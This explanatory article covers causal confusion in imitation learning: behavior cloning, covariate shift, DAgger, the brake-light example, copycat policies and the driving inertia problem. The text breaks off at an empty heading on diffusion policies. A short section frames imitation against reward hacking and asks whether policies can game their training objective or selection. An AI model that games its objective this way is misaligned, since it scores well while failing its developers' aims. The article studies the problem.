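# Causal confusion in imitation learning: when a policy copies the wrong cue, and whether that is reward hacking

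## How a policy learns from demonstrations

Imitation learning is machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of someone doing it. Engineers use it to train self-driving cars and robot arms, and to teach language models how to answer. One way it can fail is causal confusion, in which the system learns to act on a cue that merely accompanies the expert's actions in the recordings, such as a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, instead of on whatever led the expert to act. The system then predicts the recorded actions well but performs badly when it acts for itself. Researchers disagree about the diagnosis. It is also an open question whether the failure is a kind of reward hacking, which roughly means scoring well on a measure of success while missing the aim behind the measure.

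Imitation learning takes its vocabulary from control theory. A *policy* is a rule that takes in an *observation*, which is what the system perceives at a given moment, and returns an *action* or a probability for each possible action. For a car, the observation might be a camera image and the current speed, and the action a steering angle and a pedal position. The *expert* is the source of the behavior to copy, such as a human driver, a planning program, or a larger model. A *demonstration* is a recording of the expert's behavior that pairs each observation with the action the expert took. Theoretical papers usually refer to *states*. A state is the complete situation at a given moment, and an observation may show only part of it.

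### The behavior cloning objective

Behavior cloning is the simplest and most widely used form of imitation learning. It treats the demonstrations as an ordinary prediction problem: given the observation, predict the expert's action. Write π(a|o) for the probability that the policy π assigns to action a after observation o. Training adjusts the policy to maximize

Σ log π(a|o)

where the sum runs over every observation-action pair in the demonstrations. The logarithm makes confident errors expensive. A policy that gave the expert's action a probability of 0.9 loses about 0.1 on that pair, and a policy that gave it 0.01 loses about 4.6. In practice programmers flip the sign and minimize the result, which then goes by the name of negative log-likelihood or log loss.

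The formula contains only observations and recorded actions. It has no term for whether an action was good or what prompted the expert to take it, so using any feature of the observation that helps predict the action will raise the sum.

A language model is a policy in the same sense. It produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the observation is the text so far and the action is the next token. In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on example answers. Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, write the loss for a prompt x and a reference answer y as

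−Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

averaged over the examples, where yₜ is the answer's token number t and y₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before it. Call the prompt and the earlier tokens o, call the next token a, and this is the cloning objective with its sign flipped. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, accordingly describe cloning with the log loss as the basis of language modeling, and Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, give supervised fine-tuning and behavior cloning a single row in their comparison of training methods.

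*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on web-browsing agents, points out that token-by-token training gives every token of an example the same weight, whether it belongs to the action the agent executes or to filler in the reasoning before it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, describes the outcome as a model that learns the format, phrasing and shape of a good answer but not why the expert's path was a good one.

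### Held-out loss and closed-loop performance

Developers usually first check a cloned policy by measuring its prediction error on demonstrations kept out of training, which is called the *held-out loss*. For a program that labels photographs, a low held-out loss is good evidence that the program will work, because the next photograph does not depend on the last label. But if a driving policy steers slightly too far to the left, the camera shows a different picture a moment later, and the policy has to base its next action on that picture. *Closed-loop performance* is how well the policy does when its own actions determine what it observes next. Held-out loss is an open-loop measure, because it scores the policy only on observations recorded while the expert was driving.

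Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, call the resulting mismatch feedback-driven covariate shift. *Covariate shift* means that the inputs differ between training and use, but the right response to each input stays the same. For example, the right way to steer back from the edge of a road does not change, but a careful driver's recordings may include very little driving near the edge. Spencer and colleagues trace the observation to Dean Pomerleau, who in the late 1980s used recordings of human driving to train a neural network called ALVINN to steer a van. Because his drivers never strayed far off course, the network had no examples of how to recover.

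Driving research has measured the gap between error on recorded data and actual driving performance. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) reports an experiment by Codevilla and colleagues with 45 driving models, in which mean squared error on recorded data correlated only weakly with the rate of successful drives (r = 0.39). Three other error measures had correlations above 0.6, so the choice of measure explains only part of the gap. *Hybrid Imitation-Learning Motion Planner for Urban Driving* (2024) compares planners, the programs that choose a car's path, in the nuPlan simulator. The simulator's open-loop score measures how closely a planner follows the expert's route, while its closed-loop scores measure safety, comfort and how well the planner avoids collisions.

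| Planner | Kind | Open loop | Closed loop, other traffic does not react | Closed loop, other traffic reacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 82 | 57 | 54 |
| PDM-Open | learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM | hand-written rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | samples and compares candidate paths | 42 | 93 | 92 |

The ranking nearly reverses, but these planners differ in much besides their fit to the recordings, so the table cannot show that a better fit makes a planner worse. A comparison within one family of models gives better evidence. In *Lao Siji* (2026), a study that adapts the driver-assistance software openpilot, training longer on recorded human driving gave the lowest open-loop error in the family, but it did not clearly change the closed-loop score and added the most at-fault failures. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*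 (2026), which examines how strongly robot policies respond to errors in their position readings, reports a similar pattern. Among 16 policies of one type, those that looked most robust on recorded data tended to succeed least often when they controlled the robot, even with perfect readings.

### How errors add up over a task

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bounds on how much harm a small prediction error can do. Suppose a task lasts T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and the policy's action differs from the expert's with probability ε, averaged over the states that the *expert* visits. The expected total cost of the cloned policy then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. This is because the chance of ever leaving the expert's path during the task is at most Tε,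 and in the worst case the policy never returns to it and incurs the full cost at every remaining step, of which there are at most T.

Suppose instead that ε is the error rate on the states that the *policy* visits. The extra cost is then at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1 and the bound becomes Tε. If one mistake can't be undone, such as a step off a cliff, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

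If a policy disagrees with the expert in one state out of 1,000 (ε = 0.001) on a 100-step task, the first bound allows 10 extra mistakes and the second allows 0.1. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen which shows that the larger figure is not only the result of a loose proof. In the example, each output serves as the input for the next prediction, so a wrong output throws off the ones after it until a second error happens to cancel the first. At the same error rate, their formula for the example gives about 4.7 expected mistakes over 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps it gives about 284, whereas a test on correct inputs would suggest only one.

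DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm from Ross and colleagues, runs the current policy, has the expert give the right action for each state the policy reaches, and trains the next policy on all the state-action pairs collected so far. After enough rounds, the training data cover the states that the policy itself reaches, and the second bound applies.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, a human player demonstrated steering on a track that floats in space, and the researchers measured how often the kart fell off. More laps of human driving did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were nearly alike and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned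 policy often got Mario stuck directly against one, and more demonstrations did not help because none showed what to do from that position.

Later work has narrowed the claim that cloning must suffer from long tasks. Foster and colleagues assume an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, and a set of candidate policies Π that includes the expert's own. They show that cloning with the log loss then falls short of the expert's total reward by at most

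8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of demonstrations and R is the range of the total reward. The length of the task does not appear, although R may grow with it. Their proof looks at whole runs instead of single steps. Until the first disagreement, the policy and the expert have passed through the same states, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is the same whichever of them is in control.

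The results depend heavily on the assumptions. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert that follows a good policy but errs at random at a fixed rate. Once that rate exceeds roughly one error per run, the number of demonstrations a learner needs to match the error-free policy grows exponentially with the length of the task. The growth is only polynomial if the learner can ask the same unreliable expert what to do in the states the learner itself reaches. Continuous control, where an action is a quantity such as a force and is never exactly right, can be harder still. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) contrasts the quadratic worst case for discrete problems with continuous control, where errors can compound exponentially.

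Language-model agents, which work through a task over many turns, face the same mismatch. Li and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to repair software, using runs of a larger model as the expert, and tested it on real programming issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Supervised fine-tuning raised the share of issues solved from 11.2% to 22.9%, and a version of DAgger reached 27.3%. They also measured the distance between the fine-tuned model's token probabilities and the expert's on text the fine-tuned model had produced. The distance fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued, as covariate shift would predict. Covariate shift is probably not the only factor, because on-policy distillation, which trains entirely on the smaller model's own runs, solved 23.4%, barely more than fine-tuning. Li and colleagues attribute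 this to early runs that fail before they reach anything worth learning from.

### Why imitation appeals to people worried about reward hacking

The main alternative to imitation is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries out actions, a reward function scores the results, and training shifts the policy toward whatever scores well. The reward function is usually a simplification of what its designers want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes the relationship between the learner and the reward function as adversarial, because training tends to find flaws in the specification that yield high reward, whether or not anyone intended the resulting behavior. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) shows formally that if training may choose among all possible policies, only trivial pairs of true and simplified rewards cannot be hacked. Among the ways forward listed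 in its conclusion is to pursue methods that do not optimize a reward function.

Behavior cloning appears to avoid reward specification, since nobody writes a reward function for it or trains a model to supply one. Inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, infers a reward from the demonstrations and then optimizes it. Demonstrations can also convey details that a formula would omit. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a person who could not specify how firmly to grasp a wet cup can simply grasp one. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls demonstration a more natural way than a single number to specify nuanced preferences, but warns that imitation has its own drawbacks and needs further safeguards.

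Developers can check quality by training only on *accepted examples*, those that a person, a filter or a test has selected as good enough to imitate. Li and colleagues did this for their fine-tuned model, using software tests to select the expert's runs. A policy trained this way has no reward to inflate, but training still maximizes the probability of the recorded actions, and the recordings still have to be selected. Can a policy game that probability or the selection process instead?

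## Causal confusion: the brake light and the experiments of 2019

A cloned policy can assign a high probability to the expert's recorded actions without having learned what the expert was responding to. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the hypothetical example of two identically designed neural networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A sees the windshield and the dashboard, and network B sees the same image with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but only B drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and A has learned to brake only when the light is on. This rule fits the recordings even though the light is an effect of braking, not its cause.

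De Haan and colleagues called this failure "causal confusion" in a 2018 workshop version of their paper and "causal misidentification" in the 2019 version. Later papers have kept the first name. The cloned policy fails because it misidentifies the causes of the expert's actions. The telltale symptom is that a policy with more information performs worse, as network A does even though it sees everything B sees and the dashboard as well.

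The workshop version distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does poorly on new ones from the same source. Network A would do well on new recordings of the same driver, because the light comes on with braking in those too. Network A is also no harder to train, since both networks reach the same training error.

### Causes, nuisance variables and the confounder

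The observation at a given moment, X, consists of n separate features, X₁ to Xₙ, and A is the expert's action at that moment. De Haan and colleagues call the features that influence A *causes* and all the others *nuisance variables*. A pedestrian in front of the car is a cause of braking, and the brake light is a nuisance variable. Nuisance variables are also known as spurious correlates, but the correlation is real and holds in any recording of the same expert.

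The correlation arises from the order of events, which the paper draws as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it influences. Arrows run from the previous state and the previous action to every present feature, but only the features that cause the present action have an arrow to it. The brake light has no such arrow, yet it still correlates with braking. Suppose a pedestrian stepped into the road a moment ago and the driver braked. The light is now on, and the driver is still braking because the pedestrian is still there. The previous state and action, which the paper calls Z, are therefore a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two variables correlate although neither causes the other.

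Once the policy takes over from the expert, its own actions become part of Z. The brake light then shows whether the policy braked a moment ago, which doesn't indicate what a careful driver would do now. A pedestrian in the road is still a reason to brake.

### The brake light in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes in five episodes of 20 frames each. In each frame, the brake light shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame.

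| | Driver brakes | Driver does not brake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Light off | 5 | 895 | 900 |

The rule "brake if the light is on" makes two errors per episode. It misses the frame in which the driver starts to brake, because the light is still off, and it brakes one frame too long at the end. That makes 10 errors in 1,000 frames, so the rule is right 99% of the time. A policy that uses the road instead of the light, but gets 3% of frames wrong because of glare or half-hidden pedestrians, is right 97% of the time.

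The light rule also has a lower loss under the cloning objective. If each policy gives its chosen action a probability equal to its accuracy, the average log loss is about 0.06 for the light rule and 0.13 for the policy that watches the road.

On the road, the car starts with its brake light off. The policy that follows the light doesn't brake, so the light stays off and the car never brakes. The policy that relies on the view of the road still gets 3% of frames wrong, but it brakes for most pedestrians.

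Combining the two cues does not solve the problem. If misreadings of the road are random and unrelated to the light, then among the frames in which the light is off but the road seems to require braking, about 5 are real starts of braking and about 27 are misreadings. Braking is the right prediction in only 15% of these frames, so a policy that picks the more probable action will not brake. The best combination of the two cues is right in 99.2% of frames, better than either cue alone, but it still never starts to brake. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

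### Setting a variable instead of observing it

In the recording, the driver brakes in 95% of the frames where the light is on. Now suppose a passenger controls the light with a switch and turns it on at random moments. The driver ignores the light, so she brakes in only 10% of the frames where it is on, the same share as in the whole recording.

The observed share of 95% is written p(brake | light on), and the share of 10% is p(brake | do(light on)). The *do* marks an *intervention*, which sets a variable from outside instead of observing its value. In the causal graph, an intervention deletes the arrows into the variable and keeps the arrows out of it. The switch cuts the link from the driver's last action to the light, so the light no longer carries information about the traffic.

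De Haan and colleagues apply the same idea to the whole observation. They treat any shift in the policy's observation X as an intervention on X, so a policy that correctly models p(A | do(X)) will be robust to the shift. Under such an intervention, the expert's action varies only with its causes. Not everyone accepts that this makes the problem causal.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" also proves that modeling p(A | do(X)) correctly requires the correct graph. Suppose a learner's causal model matches the expert's p(A | do(X)) for every X and A, and both models are *faithful*, meaning that their graphs account for every independence in the probabilities. Intervening on X removes the arrows into X, so a feature is then independent of A exactly when no arrow runs from it to A. Since the two models agree on which features are independent of A, they have the same arrows into A. The proof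 shows that a robust policy needs the correct graph, but not that recordings are enough to learn it.

Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, a method that trains policies with the help of the human expert's eye movements, put a similar requirement on the policy's own output. If s stands for the values of the causes, and t and t′ for any two settings of the nuisance variables, then a robust policy π satisfies

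P(π(o) | do(s, t)) = P(π(o) | do(s, t′))

In words, changing the nuisance variables does not change the policy's actions. They point out that a policy that always takes the same action also passes this test, so robustness alone does not make a policy good.

### More information, worse performance

To produce the failure on purpose, de Haan and colleagues took five standard tasks and added the previous action to the policy's input. In many control tasks good actions change smoothly over time, so the previous action predicts the next one well. The five tasks were MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley; Hopper, which uses a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari video games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs the researchers had trained with reinforcement learning.

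The researchers trained two policies per task on the same demonstrations, with identical networks. In the CONFOUNDED condition, the policy's input included the previous action, shown as one extra number in MountainCar, three in Hopper, and a small white digit in a corner of the screen in the Atari games. In the ORIGINAL condition, random noise replaced the extra numbers, and the game images had no digit.

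All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the ORIGINAL policies approached the expert's reward. The CONFOUNDED policies needed many more demonstrations to reach the same level, or never reached it. In Pong, the CONFOUNDED policy had the lower held-out loss but also the lower reward, so a developer who chose between the two policies by held-out loss would pick the worse player. The same reversal appears in the workshop version's results for Walker2d, a two-legged robot.

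The two conditions differed only in the extra input, so that input probably caused the loss of reward. The experiments cannot show how often such inputs occur in practice, because the researchers added them.

The effect also appears with other experts and other games. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded people playing 15 Atari games for a total of 1,160 minutes and trained cloned policies with and without the digit. For each game and condition, they trained eight networks and tested each with 100 random seeds. The average score was lower with the digit in all 15 games. The drop ranged from about 1% in Freeway to 64% in DemonAttack, and in Qbert the score fell from 8,646 to 3,597.

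*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that the score Pong normally displays at the top of the screen acted as a nuisance variable, though nobody had added it deliberately. A policy trained on the normal images did poorly both on those images and on images with the score masked. A policy trained on masked images played well whether or not the score was visible. The paper also tracked a cloned policy during training on Pong with the digit and found that its accuracy on five held-out demonstrations did not follow its score in the game. Stopping training at the best validation accuracy, the usual defense against overfitting, would therefore not have helped.

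### Driving with and without a record of past positions

For evidence from a more realistic task, de Haan and colleagues used an experiment that Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) had run for a different purpose in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*. Wang, Devin and colleagues trained policies to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, using 2.5 million frames from the game's own navigation system as the expert data. They disturbed the expert's actions every 30 seconds so that the recordings would include recoveries from mistakes.

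The policies received the view from the car and an overhead view of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, which the system derived from the camera image. In some versions, the overhead view also showed where the car had recently been. The researchers tested each policy in eight new locations, with ten runs of about ten minutes of game time in each. If the car was stuck or stationary for 30 seconds, the game's driver took over, which counted as an intervention.

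| Overhead view | Past positions shown | Held-out error | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with the car | no | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Turns with the car | yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| North always up | no | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
| North always up | yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 | 6.60 |

Wang and colleagues label the held-out error "perplexity", but they describe it as the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions, and a true perplexity cannot be below 1. If the logarithms are natural, an error of 0.834 means that the policy gave the expert's action a probability of about 43% in a typical frame, and 0.989 means about 37%. The policies that saw past positions predicted the expert better, but they drove at most about half as far between interventions and had roughly two to three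 times as many collisions.

De Haan and colleagues reproduce the figures for the view that turns with the car and call them strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic imitation learning. The car's past positions contain useful information, but they also reveal its previous actions. Wang and colleagues had explained the results differently, saying that behavior cloning tends to overfit to the expert's data distribution.

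The experiment does not show which explanation is right, because nobody tested what the policies had learned from the past positions. The results also varied widely between runs. In the view that turns with the car, the standard deviation for collisions was 5.72 with past positions and 2.55 without. Still, all three driving measures were worse with past positions in both views.

In another of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, adding a road map to the overhead view that turns with the car also shortened the distance between interventions, from 268.95 to 218.94, but held-out error rose slightly, from 0.989 to 1.010. An extra input can therefore make driving worse without making the expert easier to predict, so lower held-out error combined with worse driving is a more specific sign of causal confusion than worse driving alone.

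### Searching for the right graph

Masking the dashboard works if someone knows that the brake light is the problem. De Haan and colleagues wanted a method that finds the nuisance variables by itself.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" first shows why statistics on the recordings are not enough to identify the true causes. The PC algorithm, a standard method for inferring causal graphs from passive data, would count a feature as a cause if it still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. In MountainCar with the previous action added as a nuisance variable, the two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action, and the nuisance variable carried 0.654. Given the previous state and action, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so none of the three looked like a cause, and the nuisance variable scored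 highest. The test fails because the previous state and action fully determine the present state in this task, so present features add no information. Many realistic tasks have features that are determined in this way.

Ranking the candidate graphs by how well they fit the recordings does not reliably work either. When de Haan and colleagues tried this on Hopper in the workshop version, the correct graph ranked 743rd out of 16,384, and the top-ranked graphs included nuisance variables.

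The remedy therefore adds limited experimentation after training. It represents a candidate graph G as n binary digits, one per feature, with a 1 for each feature that is a cause in the graph. MountainCar has three features (position, velocity and the added previous action), which gives 2³ = 8 candidates, and the correct one is 110. Hopper has 14 features, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 candidates.

Training a separate network for each candidate would soon become impossible, so a single network f covers them all:

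π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, which sets every feature with a 0 in G to zero. The network also receives G, so it can distinguish a feature that happens to be zero from one that G has removed. During training, the program repeatedly draws graphs uniformly at random and adjusts the network to predict the expert's action from the remaining features. After training, setting G to 110 gives a policy that uses position and velocity and ignores the previous action.

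The search for the best graph assigns a weight wᵢ to each feature and gives each graph a probability

p(G) ∝ exp(w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ)

This leaves n weights to estimate instead of 2ⁿ scores. With 30 features, that is 30 weights instead of about a billion scores. The paper gives two ways to estimate the weights.

In *policy execution*, the program draws a graph from p(G), runs the matching policy for one episode and records the total reward. It then uses linear regression to fit the weights to all the results so far, and draws another graph. After a set number of episodes, it returns the most probable graph.

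In *expert query* mode, the program runs a mixture of all the candidate policies and collects the states it reaches. It then asks the expert what to do in the states where the candidates' actions differ most. In the car example, a useful state would have a pedestrian ahead and the brake light off, because policies that rely on the light would act differently from policies that rely on the view of the road. The program then scores graphs by how well their policies match the expert's answers.

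Policy execution needs a reward, although behavior cloning is meant to work without one. Policy execution uses the reward only to choose which features the policy may rely on, and the policy still learns what to do with those features from the recordings.

### How the remedy performed

The comparison included three other methods. DAgger, from the previous section, has the expert label states the policy reaches, then retrains the policy on those labels. Dropout hides random features during training but leaves them all visible when the policy runs. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains the policy in the environment until its behavior resembles the demonstrations.

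| Method | What it needs besides demonstrations | MountainCar and Hopper | Atari games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by policy execution | total reward of each run | close to ORIGINAL after tens of episodes | equal to ORIGINAL on Pong and UpNDown, better than CONFOUNDED on Enduro |
| Search by expert queries | an expert who answers questions | closed part of the gap with few queries | ineffective |
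| DAgger | an expert who answers questions | similar rewards only after hundreds of queries (MountainCar) or tens of thousands (Hopper) | no result reported |
| Dropout | nothing | some improvement, but less than the search | improvement only on UpNDown |
| GAIL | practice runs in the environment | Hopper only: as good as policy execution after about 1,500 episodes | no better than chance |

In MountainCar and Hopper, de Haan and colleagues confirmed that the search had found the correct graph. In Pong, they altered the features that the search had classed as nuisance variables and reconstructed the image. The digit changed, but the ball and paddles stayed where they were. When they altered an equal number of randomly chosen features, the ball and paddles changed too.

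GAIL learned Hopper about equally well with and without the previous action in its input. This fits the diagnosis of causal confusion, because GAIL trains on the policy's own runs, where repeating the last action does not help.

The expert queries failed on all three Atari games. De Haan and colleagues believe this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect *proxy* (a measurable stand-in) for reward. The workshop version explains that two quite different policies may both be optimal. A graph can therefore lose points when its policy plays well but differently from the expert, and a policy that usually agrees with the expert can still lose the game.

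### What the remedy depends on

The search can only keep or drop whole features, so it needs *disentangled* features, each of which describes one aspect of the scene. If a single number mixes the position of the ball with the previous action, no choice of G can keep one and drop the other. De Haan and colleagues tested this on MountainCar by rotating the input at random, so that each number became a mixture of position, velocity and previous action. After 30 episodes of policy execution, the reward was −145 with the mixed features and −137 with the separate ones. After 20 expert queries, it was −165 against −140. (Rewards in MountainCar are negative, and values closer to zero are better.)

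Images are not already divided into separate features, so for the Atari games the researchers trained a β-VAE, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers from which it can rebuild the image. The training also encourages the numbers to be independent of each other. They used 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. The compression itself lowered the scores somewhat, so the table uses an ORIGINAL policy with the same compressed images for comparison.

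Later tests suggest that this step is a weak point. The 2021 paper on object-aware regularization applied the method to 27 Atari games with the previous action on screen. It left out the search, the part meant to find the causes, because the paper was about learning without further interaction. The median score was 36.2%, against 44.1% for plain cloning, on a scale where random play scores 0% and human play scores 100%. The researchers suggest that this may be because disentangled features are hard to extract from images. The comparison is not entirely fair without the search, but they report that adding interaction with the environment improved the results only slightly.

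The number of features is a further obstacle. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion in Observations* (2025) describes a robot policy whose image encoder produces 512 × 15 × 20 = 153,600 numbers per image, far too many to try every possible graph. The paper's method learns a graph while training the policy, without disentangled features.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, propose a method that needs neither the reward nor the queries. It relies on engineers choosing how a demonstration starts, which they can usually do. They start the expert from randomly chosen states and look for state variables that correlate both with a given feature at the start and with the expert's next few actions. If they find none, they mask the feature. In CartPole, where the task is to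 balance a pole on a moving cart, they added a square whose color showed the last action, and their method did nearly as well as covering the square by hand. In Reacher, which simulates an arm with two joints, it beat plain cloning but did worse than covering the added cue by hand, probably because the features were not fully disentangled.

De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their remedy only in synthetic settings, where they had added the nuisance variable themselves. Outside such tests, a policy can often infer its previous action from a series of past observations, even without a digit on the screen showing it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies this more specific and very common form of the problem.

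## Copying one's own last action

Giving a policy the last few camera frames provides information a driver needs that a single frame leaves out, such as how fast the car ahead is moving. But since at least 2005, researchers have reported that cloned policies sometimes perform worse with past observations than with the current one alone, even when they predict held-out demonstrations better. Wen, Lin and colleagues, in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, attribute many of these failures to one spurious correlate, the expert's previous action.

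In their example, a driver waiting at a red light brakes until the light turns green and then accelerates. With 0 for braking and 1 for accelerating, the recorded actions are 0, 0, …, 0, 1, 1, …, 1. A policy that repeats the previous action is right at every step except the one where the driver switches pedals. On the road, it would never accelerate, because its own previous action would always be braking. A *copycat policy* is a cloned policy that in effect repeats the previous action, which it infers from its observation history.

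Wen and colleagues expect a policy to copy its last action when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover past actions from the observation history. Two consecutive frames are often enough to recover them.

### Measuring the copying

Wen and colleagues tested this on six simulated robots, using policies that received joint positions but not velocities. Each cloned policy received the current observation and the one before it. The researchers then recorded the actions of the expert and the clone, and trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine actions alone. If the clone is copying its last action, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's.

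They were easier to predict on all six robots, four of which are in the table. The errors are mean squared errors whose units differ between rows, so only the two errors within a row are comparable.

| Robot | Error for the expert's actions | Error for the clone's actions | Expert's error divided by clone's | Clone's reward as a share of the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (×10⁻²) | 9.81 | 2.97 | 3.3 | 61% |
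| Walker2d (×10⁻²) | 2.47 | 0.46 | 5.4 | 24% |
| Hopper (×10⁻³) | 8.60 | 1.07 | 8.0 | 16% |
| Humanoid (×10⁻¹) | 6.93 | 0.18 | 38.5 | 11% |

The more predictable a clone's actions were relative to the expert's, the less reward the clone earned. The failures also looked like copying. A Walker2d clone kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it, and fell over. Some HalfCheetah clones never started moving.

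The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the robots differ in difficulty. On Hopper and Humanoid, even DAgger fell far short of the expert. A stalled robot will also produce predictable actions, whatever made it stall. On five of the six robots, the clones earned more reward with the second observation than without it, though still much less than the expert.

### Removing only the excess information

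One could try to keep the policy from copying the previous action by hiding that action from it. Wen and colleagues split the policy into two networks. An *encoder* turns the observation history into a list of numbers, eₜ, and a *decoder* predicts the next action, aₜ, from eₜ. A third network, the *adversary*, trains to recover the previous action, aₜ₋₁, from eₜ, while the encoder trains to make this difficult.

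In its simplest form, this method removes too much. The previous action and the next one are usually similar, so an encoder that hides everything about aₜ₋₁ also hides much of what the decoder needs to predict aₜ. The researchers therefore also give the adversary the correct next action. In terms of entropy, written H, which measures remaining uncertainty, the encoder now maximizes

H(aₜ₋₁ | eₜ, aₜ)

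instead of H(aₜ₋₁ | eₜ). They call this a *target-conditioned adversary*, since the next action is the target of the prediction.

At the traffic light, the last action and the next action are the same at nearly every step. An adversary given "brake" as the next action can predict that the last action was also "brake", so training does not push the encoder to remove evidence that the car should brake. When the light turns green, the next action is to accelerate but the last one was to brake. An encoding that reveals the last action now improves the adversary's prediction, so training penalizes it. Training therefore removes only the information about the last action that can't be inferred from the next action.

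The full method adds an *information bottleneck*, a penalty on the amount of information that passes from the encoder to the decoder. The encoder and decoder together minimize

prediction error + λ · information passed on − α · adversary's error

where λ and α set the weight of the two added terms.

The researchers tested on Hopper whether the excess information was gone. A network given only the next action predicted the previous one with an error of 5.00 × 10⁻³. When the network was also given the ordinary clone's encoding, the error fell to 0.38 × 10⁻³. With the encoding from the target-conditioned adversary instead, the error was 5.97 × 10⁻³, so that encoding did not help.

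The full method made the actions less predictable and raised the reward on all six robots. The reward rose from 293 to 1,086 on Hopper and from 592 to 1,296 on Walker2d. On HalfCheetah it reached 1,250, close to the expert's 1,336, but on Humanoid it rose only from 565 to 671, far below the expert's 4,963. This is better evidence than the correlation across robots that copying does harm, because the method changes the policy while the task stays the same. It doesn't isolate the effect of copying, though, because the bottleneck without any adversary also raised the reward on five of the six robots.

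On Hopper, held-out loss would have favored the ordinary clone, which was the copycat. It predicted the expert's next action with an error of 0.89 × 10⁻³, compared with 9.48 × 10⁻³ for the version with the target-conditioned adversary and no bottleneck. Yet that version got a reward of 683, more than twice the ordinary clone's.

The method needs no reward or interaction with the environment during training, but its user has to know in advance that the previous action is the nuisance variable. Wen and colleagues also report that the gains were not yet significant when the policy worked from images.

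### Cars that stop and do not start again

Codevilla, Santana and colleagues had already described a closely related failure in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019). They called it the *inertia problem*, in which a cloned driving policy stops too often and has difficulty starting again. They traced it to a spurious correlation between low speed and no acceleration. In recordings of city traffic, a stationary car is usually waiting for something, so in most of those frames the driver isn't pressing the accelerator. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) classes inertia as a special case of causal confusion. A policy that receives its own speed as input can develop the problem without seeing earlier frames, because the speed already reflects what the car has been doing.

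As a remedy, Codevilla and colleagues gave the network a second output that had to predict the car's speed. In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues instead tried to identify the causes of the driver's speed. They compressed an overhead view of the traffic into 128 features and kept only the two whose past values improved the prediction of future speed, a criterion known as Granger causality. This criterion finds true causes only if the data include every variable that matters, an assumption the paper states.

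Samsami and colleagues counted a run in the CARLA driving simulator as an inertia failure if the car had almost zero speed for at least 15 seconds before time ran out. They report that their method reduced inertia by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30% compared with earlier methods. They measured both because a policy can easily reduce inertia by pressing the accelerator more often, which also causes more crashes.

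### Diffusion policies: too little copying?

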